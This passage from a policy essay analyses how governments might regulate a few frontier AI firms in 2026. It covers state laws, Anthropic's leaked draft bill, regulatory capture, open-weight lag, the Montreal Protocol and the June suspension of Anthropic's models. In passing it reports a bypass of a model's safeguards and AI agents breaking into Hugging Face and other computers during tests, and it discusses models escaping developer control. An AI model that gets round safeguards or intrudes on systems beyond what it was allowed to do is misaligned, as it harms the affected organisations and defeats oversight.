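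The figures of 50 people and $1 billion in the American laws determine which dangers a covered company has to plan for, not which companies are covered. The two figures are roughly consistent, since 50 deaths come to $650 million at the US Department of Transportation's value of $13 million per death.

These laws mostly address severe harm and leave out an important kind of harm that comes from a model's reach. In California, harm counts as catastrophic only if the model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. If a faulty update to a popular model shut down hospitals and airlines for a day, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024, the losses could be several times $1 billion and still not meet California's definition. The EU's definition would probably cover such an outage,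 because it includes large effects that spread through a model's reach. In the first section's grid, the American laws cover the reactor accident and mostly leave out the payment outage. That fits the narrow version of the argument, which requires both irreversible harm and control by a few firms.

### Why Anthropic's draft bill angered its allies

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block only a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the figures in the table. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and an evaluator who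 found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that Anthropic's draft bill could let evaluators certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to its developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of failing to block it. The bill would also override many state laws without letting the Commerce Department update safety standards later. Hashim praises the provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

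The bill's focus on near-term risk has the same problem as the ordinary test for an injunction, because a judge may not see a small chance of an enormous disaster as imminent. But a court does protect a company from a president who wants to punish it, and Anthropic had reason to worry. The government had banned the company from the Pentagon months before making it suspend its newest models in June, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered, though weaker than the main bill in the House.

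Four days after the leak, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had said it would revise the draft. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the company wanted to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reply at length and calls the change an improvement but still unacceptable.

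### Are companies obeying the laws?

There is little public evidence, partly because the laws are new. New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until January 2027, and California's had been in force for less than a year when researchers began to assess it. Developers report incidents confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised summary each year starting in 2027.

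A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard compliance can be to judge. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been unclear. SB 53 largely holds companies to promises they write themselves, so violations are harder to establish when those promises are vague.

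Two reports published that autumn defend this approach as a first step. In *Regulating the Frontier*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey (2026) thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons, and the state checks their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for California's governor recommended the approach.

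The Carnegie report leaves much for California to settle, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should read first. It also says the state needs better evaluators, fuller reports of serious incidents and a way to address recursive self-improvement. These are mostly judgements about how the law should work, not findings about whether particular companies have complied. One of the report's contributors now works for Anthropic and another for the California office that receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser to the project, has since joined OpenAI. The contributors know the subject well, but some now work for organisations they might otherwise have to criticise.

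California has begun to improve AI auditing through two laws that Newsom signed in September. SB 813 and AB 1405 set up a system for approving and registering AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

### What could Congress pass?

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the whole House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The most important for frontier developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan and others. Its duties increase with a developer's size and include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set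 national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Act uses the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as California.

The hardest question has been whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. But Trahan published a summary on 19 November under which states could keep rules that protect people better than the federal ones, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. California, New York and Illinois have already tried to avoid some of the conflict by letting developers meet certain duties by following equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build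 Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The new members take their seats in January. According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, hearings will probably come first, and Congress is now much less likely to override state laws. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to lead the Senate committee responsible for AI, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has drafted a bill to make developers liable when their systems do things that would be illegal for a person.

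A Senate bill normally needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favor, it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Trump has opposed binding safety rules for AI, so the three proposals to let a new federal regulator block dangerous models are much harder to enact than a bill on whistleblowers or incident reports, which members of both parties might support.

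The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which wants AI development to slow down, suggests ways around the veto. Congress could add money for CAISI, the federal AI testing body formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, to a spending bill that the president can't easily reject, or it could make company employees testify under oath. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects Congress to ask whether recent changes to CAISI's leadership and staff have weakened its independence.

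States may act sooner, though the White House can influence them too. Early in 2026 it told Utah's legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill with much the same thresholds as California's. The bill, written by a Republican, had passed a committee vote without opposition, but it died in the state Senate.

California is considering much stronger rules. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes expert recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November. Under these, the state would set minimum safety standards itself and require independent tests during training, development and deployment. It could also limit recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order a model shut down immediately. If legislators adopt the plan, the state's choice of threshold will matter much more, because companies above it would face tests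 and possible shutdown orders as well as having to publish their safety plans.

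## How could regulating a few firms fail or backfire?

Stricter rules do more damage when they go wrong. They could protect the companies lawmakers wanted to restrain, fail to reach some developers, or help a foreign rival catch up. A government that can shut down a model could also use that power to punish a company it dislikes.

### Rules that protect the firms they bind

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want, and that it mostly benefits them. Economists call this regulatory capture. Suppose a rule keeps out new competitors, which lets ten firms charge each of their 300 million customers an extra $10 a year. The firms gain an average of $300 million each, so they have good reason to pay lobbyists to keep the rule. Hardly any customers would spend time fighting it, because each loses only $10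 a year.

One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could fly between American cities. It had not let in a new major airline since Congress created it in 1938, and Congress began to take away that power only in 1978. The FAA oversaw the safety of the same airlines, and flying became far safer even though the agency was sometimes too close to manufacturers. Capture probably does more harm when officials choose who may compete than when they test products against a standard that any company can meet.

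Rules can also entrench large firms unintentionally, because much of the cost of complying is the same whatever a firm's size. A bill of $20 million a year is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $100 million. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* makes this objection to requiring approval of AI models before release, and adds that few economists were surprised when Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023.

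Some of the best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect on 25 May 2018. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 websites used that year for services such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites had cut their use of these vendors by 15 per cent. They were more likely to keep the big ones, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent.

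Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but concentration in advertising, which had risen by 25 per cent at first, was still 6 per cent above its old level. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that the market became more concentrated.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years, and that growth could hide a lasting effect of the law. Regulators also fined nobody over these practices until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Because officials barely enforced the law, its results can't show what strict enforcement would do.

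### Would licensing leave power with the insiders?

Jeremy Howard, an Australian computer scientist, worried more that regulation would concentrate power than about its effect on prices. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as no manufacturer can guarantee that a computer will do none. A regulator who wanted certainty would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted version of the model. The developer's staff would still have the full model and could extend their advantage by using it to build better ones. The licensing board would decide who else could have full access, and might become the most powerful group in the world.

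Howard wanted governments to regulate how people use AI instead, especially in risky fields such as medicine. He argued that developing a model can't be harmful because it can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. That argument now looks weaker, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used them. Rules on using AI in hospitals or banks would not have applied.

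His warning about power has held up better because it doesn't depend on whether regulators are honest. Even a perfectly fair licensing board would leave only a few organizations with the strongest models. But his remedy, publishing the models, would also give them to people who want to make a pathogen. It is a good remedy only if defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

### Does Anthropic want rules that suit Anthropic?

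In 2026 critics accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulator in advance. The usual accusation is that a leading company wants strict rules because its smaller rivals can't afford to comply. That doesn't fit Anthropic's leaked draft bill well, because the framework behind it covers only the largest developers.

Many safety advocates made the opposite complaint, that the bill was too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic's policy staff put its business interests and political risks ahead of safety. He thinks the company is more afraid of a government that might enforce rules against Anthropic than of one too weak to enforce them against everyone. The post also quotes Ketan Ramakrishnan, who wrote with Ball about regulating whole firms, as calling the bill "astonishingly bad".

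Charlie Bullock, quoted in the same post, argues in partial defence that the powers the bill weakens most, compared with the FRONTIER Act, are also the ones a president who disliked one AI company could most easily abuse. Someone who cared only about safety might limit those powers for that reason, so the draft alone can't show what Anthropic's motives were.

Stigler's theory applies even when a company's motives are good. A company that sincerely wants regulation will still understand its own costs better than anyone else's, and few congressional offices have staff who can check the details. The practical protection is to have other people help write the law, including people who would lose from Anthropic's version.

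### Who pays the inspector?

Exempting small firms, as the American AI laws do, partly solves the entrenchment problem, but customers may still prefer the large firms. A hospital may choose a developer that has passed an official audit over an exempt start-up that hasn't, much as websites kept Google. A start-up that can afford the audit could fix this by volunteering for it.

The other common safeguard is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a test of this in the state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and repeated some of their measurements. Auditors working under the new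 system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

An AI regulator could copy most of this, using a levy on frontier developers to fill the central fund. Repeat measurement would be the hardest part to copy. An inspector can put a second probe in a chimney to check the first reading, but two competent, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

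Evaluators can still be captured in other ways even if developers don't pay them. Only a few thousand people may understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many will have worked for a developer or hope to. An evaluator who wants a job at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient. Requiring evaluators to wait before joining a developer would help, but it would also deter some good people from becoming evaluators.

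Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed that the industry fund and staff its own regulator, modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Even with that oversight, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. An AI regulator without such an agency above it would probably be weaker than FINRA.

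### What if the technology spreads anyway?

A rule that covers ten companies does little about a capability that an eleventh gives away. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated for the research institute Epoch AI how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. They measured how much earlier the closed models had reached the same scores on an index that combines many tests. The lag had averaged four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found in October 2025.

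For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model called Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6 on the index, according to Epoch AI. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher, at 153.5, five months earlier. These scores are imprecise, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159.

The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for computer hacking and defence in October 2026. Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are, perhaps because developers prepare for those tests. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's index, the true lag would be nearer eight months.

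Open-weight models may already be capable enough for many purposes, good and bad. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, think the newest ones can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast. Criminals don't need the best model if a slightly older one is capable enough for what they want to do.

Rules for the leading firms can still give defenders time to prepare. In April Anthropic gave a group of companies and agencies early access to Mythos so that they could fix flaws in their own software. Suppose defenders with early access can fix half of the remaining flaws every two months. If they have four months before an equally capable open-weight model appears, they can fix 75 per cent of the flaws, and with six and a half months they can fix about 89 per cent. If officials spend the first two months of a four-month lead deciding who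 gets access, defenders can fix only 50 per cent.

Delaying the release of a leading model may not by itself lengthen its developer's lead over open-weight developers. If they make progress on their own, they catch up while the leader waits. If they learn partly by training on the leader's output, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in January 2025, they can't copy the new model until it is released. Nobody knows how much of their progress comes from their own work and how much from copying.

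A few months' warning also helps much less against some dangers than others. Engineers can patch a browser in a week, but the first COVID-19 vaccine approved in Britain took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome, and that was extraordinarily fast. A four-month warning of a new biological capability would mainly help governments that already had masks, tests and vaccine factories ready.

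### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

Many open-weight developers are Chinese, and an American law can't bind them. But governments have controlled an industry across borders before, and the most successful case also began with a few firms.

CFCs are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. In 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments banned these CFCs. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

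DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and only five companies made them in the United States. This made CFCs easier to regulate, because officials could count what left a few factories instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators. The large producers also had the laboratories to develop substitutes and could expect to profit from selling them. Because the American companies expected stricter rules at home, they had a reason to want the same rules for their foreign competitors. DuPont endorsed an international limit in 1986.

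Concentration wasn't enough on its own, however. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), Sunstein emphasises how much the United States stood to gain. The American government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had joined, the United States would have gained about $1.4 trillion, so it had no reason to wait for others.

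Treaty members also punished countries for staying out by ending trade in CFCs with them. A fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

| | CFCs in the late 1980s | Frontier AI in 2026 |
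|---|---|---|
| **Are there few producers?** | Yes | Yes, but open-weight developers are months behind |
| **Is there a substitute?** | Companies expected one within about five years | No |
| **Does a country gain by acting alone?** | The United States did, by a wide margin | Disputed |
| **Does staying out carry a penalty?** | Loss of trade with members | None agreed |
| **Can outsiders detect cheating?** | Yes, in the air | Partly, since large data centres are visible but their work isn't |

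Only the first condition clearly holds for AI, and it may not last. The greatest difference is the lack of a substitute. DuPont could sell the same customers a substitute for CFCs, but a country that gives up a more capable model has no equally good replacement, and its rival may gain a military advantage.

### What have the United States and China agreed?

When President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the two governments set up regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. They are almost identical, except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI.

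On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use their talks to share methods for testing advanced AI models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the talks to prevent misunderstandings, and added that nobody should have illusions about how much the two countries' interests differ.

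None of this limits what either country may build. It is more like the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, than the Montreal Protocol. The hotline was cheap and probably made accidental war less likely, but the two governments didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. An incident channel could be just as useful if an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, and the government of the attacked country had to decide whether the other government had ordered it.

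Fear of losing to China already weakens American rules. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump delayed an executive order on advanced models because he didn't want to threaten America's lead. The order would have created a voluntary reporting system. The fear is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than others. A waiting period uses up part of the lead, while requiring developers to protect their models from spies preserves it, and requiring them to report incidents hardly affects it.

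Acting alone also protects a country from its own companies' mistakes. In the American estimate for CFCs, acting alone brought more than a third of the benefits of the full treaty. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The share would probably be large if the main danger is that an American model will escape its developer's control, but small or negative if the main danger is a hostile government with a better model.

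### Eighteen days in June

Like the firms it oversees, a regulator has great leverage, because one official's decision can affect everyone who uses a model. The United States saw how this might work before it had a law on the subject.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

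According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. It also said that recalling models for such a reason would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

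Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why the order surprised lawyers. The department had long advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, provided that no underlying code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department had none. The law firm accepts that, given what the models could reportedly do, the government had some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found a rule covering every foreigner in the world unprecedented.

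On 26 June the department let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all of them were American. For a few days, officials were choosing who could use one of the world's most powerful models, which is close to what Howard had feared. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards. The order may have made the models somewhat safer.

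It also did harm. The EU had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos and lost that access within days of Anthropic's offer. Foreign experts who were using the models to defend computer networks had to stop. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, told Axios that the government had shown it would "arbitrarily and abruptly remove America's best models from all foreign use" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). That gives foreign companies a good reason to choose Chinese open-weight models, which American officials cannot switch off.

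Some people suspected that the June order against Anthropic came from a grudge. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a risk to its supply chain. EFF, a digital rights group, regards those sanctions as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* found it unclear why the June order singled out Anthropic. But two weeks after the order, officials also persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of its new models, so hostility to one company can't be the whole explanation. Because the government kept its letter secret, outsiders had little chance of learning its reasons.

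### Regulation by president

Meyer and Sitaraman (2025) had described this style of government a year earlier in *Presidential Regulation*. They argue that presidents of both parties increasingly regulate the economy themselves, using powers over foreign affairs, national security and emergencies, instead of waiting for Congress or an independent agency. President Biden's 2023 order on AI is one of the examples.

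A president can regulate quickly by skipping most of the steps that slow an agency down. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasons are poor. The law that imposes these duties doesn't apply to the president, and judges are reluctant to question decisions about national security. Meyer and Sitaraman consider regulation by the president less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law, but they expect more of it, partly because Congress is deadlocked and partly because the Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to act.

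The June order is an imperfect example, since a department issued it under an act of Congress. But that act exempts most export decisions from the usual procedures, so the effect was much the same. The order was secret, a customer had to sue to challenge it, and it lasted 18 days.

### Would a law make abuse easier or harder?

The June order persuaded some people that the government should not have power over AI models. The blogger SE Gyges (2026) pointed out in *Did Anthropic Ask For This* that only days before the order, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued in July that an approval agency would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that this risk was especially high for a product that helps people express themselves.

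This is a serious objection, but the June order is weak evidence for it, because no such agency existed. The executive order that Trump had signed ten days earlier said that it created no compulsory licensing, as the Center for American Progress notes. Officials blocked the models anyway, under an export law. Even without an AI law, then, officials can still act by using whatever older powers they can find, with fewer limits.

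Amodei had asked for a narrower power, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic said in June that it still supported such a power, but that this order was not "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato Institute (2026) concluded the day after the shutdown that Congress should pass a framework for AI. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), executives at frontier companies also began asking for formal rules, including some who had backed Trump because he promised to leave AI alone.

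Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that a real process, unlike mere discretion, has published thresholds, time limits, results that people can understand, and someone to hold responsible. None of this requires officials to reveal secrets. For decades, export rules have stated publicly how strong an encryption program must be for the rules to apply, while the government's methods of assessing it stayed classified.

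If an agency must first persuade a judge, as in Anthropic's draft bill, a model may stay in use during the court case, but without that requirement a president can hurt a company before anyone checks the reasons. One compromise is to let the agency act at once but make its order lapse unless a judge renews it. Federal courts already treat emergency orders in a similar way, and one that a judge grants without hearing the other side normally expires within 14 days. Under a 14-day limit, the government would have had to defend its June order before a judge by 26 June.

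No procedure can protect a company completely from a government determined to harm it. An administration could appoint loyal officials, or threaten the company's contracts instead of its models. But courts can sometimes intervene in time, as they did with the Pentagon's sanctions, at least when the company can afford to sue.

### Resilience instead of control

Someone who distrusts both companies and regulators might prefer to rely on neither. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. Society would then have time to adapt. They reject nonproliferation, their term for trying to keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands, and want governments to build resilience instead.

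Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a developer can prevent misuse by controlling the model, because the purpose of a request is often unclear from its text. A persuasive email to a company's staff might be marketing or the start of a fraud, and the words could be the same. The recipient's email filter has a better chance of catching the fraud, since it can check who sent the message and where its links lead. Narayanan and Kapoor also think nonproliferation makes society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few closely guarded models, one flaw or one theft affects everyone, and fewer outsiders can study the models to develop defenses.

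Events since then have supported both sides. AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and the victims recovered, which is consistent with the resilience argument. But ordinary businesses' slow adoption of AI did not protect Hugging Face from an attack that began inside OpenAI.

Resilience is also less reassuring when a single success can cause a catastrophe. Suppose people try 1,000 times to use AI for a biological attack, and society's defences stop 99 per cent of the attempts, so that about ten succeed. Society could tolerate ten successes if each did as much harm as a burglary, but if any one of them could start a pandemic, a pandemic would be almost certain. The table shows how the chance of at least one success changes if restrictions on AI models cut the number of attempts to 50, or if better defences stop 99.9 per cent of them. The figures are invented, and the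 chances are calculated as if each attempt succeeded or failed independently.

| | 1,000 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **Defences stop 99%** | Almost 100% | 39% |
| **Defences stop 99.9%** | 63% | 5% |

Neither measure is enough alone, but together they reduce the risk to about a twentieth. Governments can also build resilience by preparing to limit the damage after an attack succeeds, for example by stockpiling protective equipment. The table doesn't include these preparations.

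The two approaches overlap more than their supporters sometimes admit. Narayanan and Kapoor favour transparency rules and incident reports, because defenders need to know what has gone wrong. Howard wanted governments to make sensitive equipment such as DNA printers more secure. A regulator that makes frontier developers test their models for dangerous biological capabilities could use the results to tell a health ministry what to prepare for.

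Restricting the models and improving defences still compete for money and political attention. In the example, a government that could afford only one would do better to restrict the models, which would cut the risk to 39 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for better defences. But that advantage would last only until open-weight models caught up. The number of attempts would then return to 1,000, and if the government had spent nothing on better defences in the meantime, the risk would again be almost 100 per cent.
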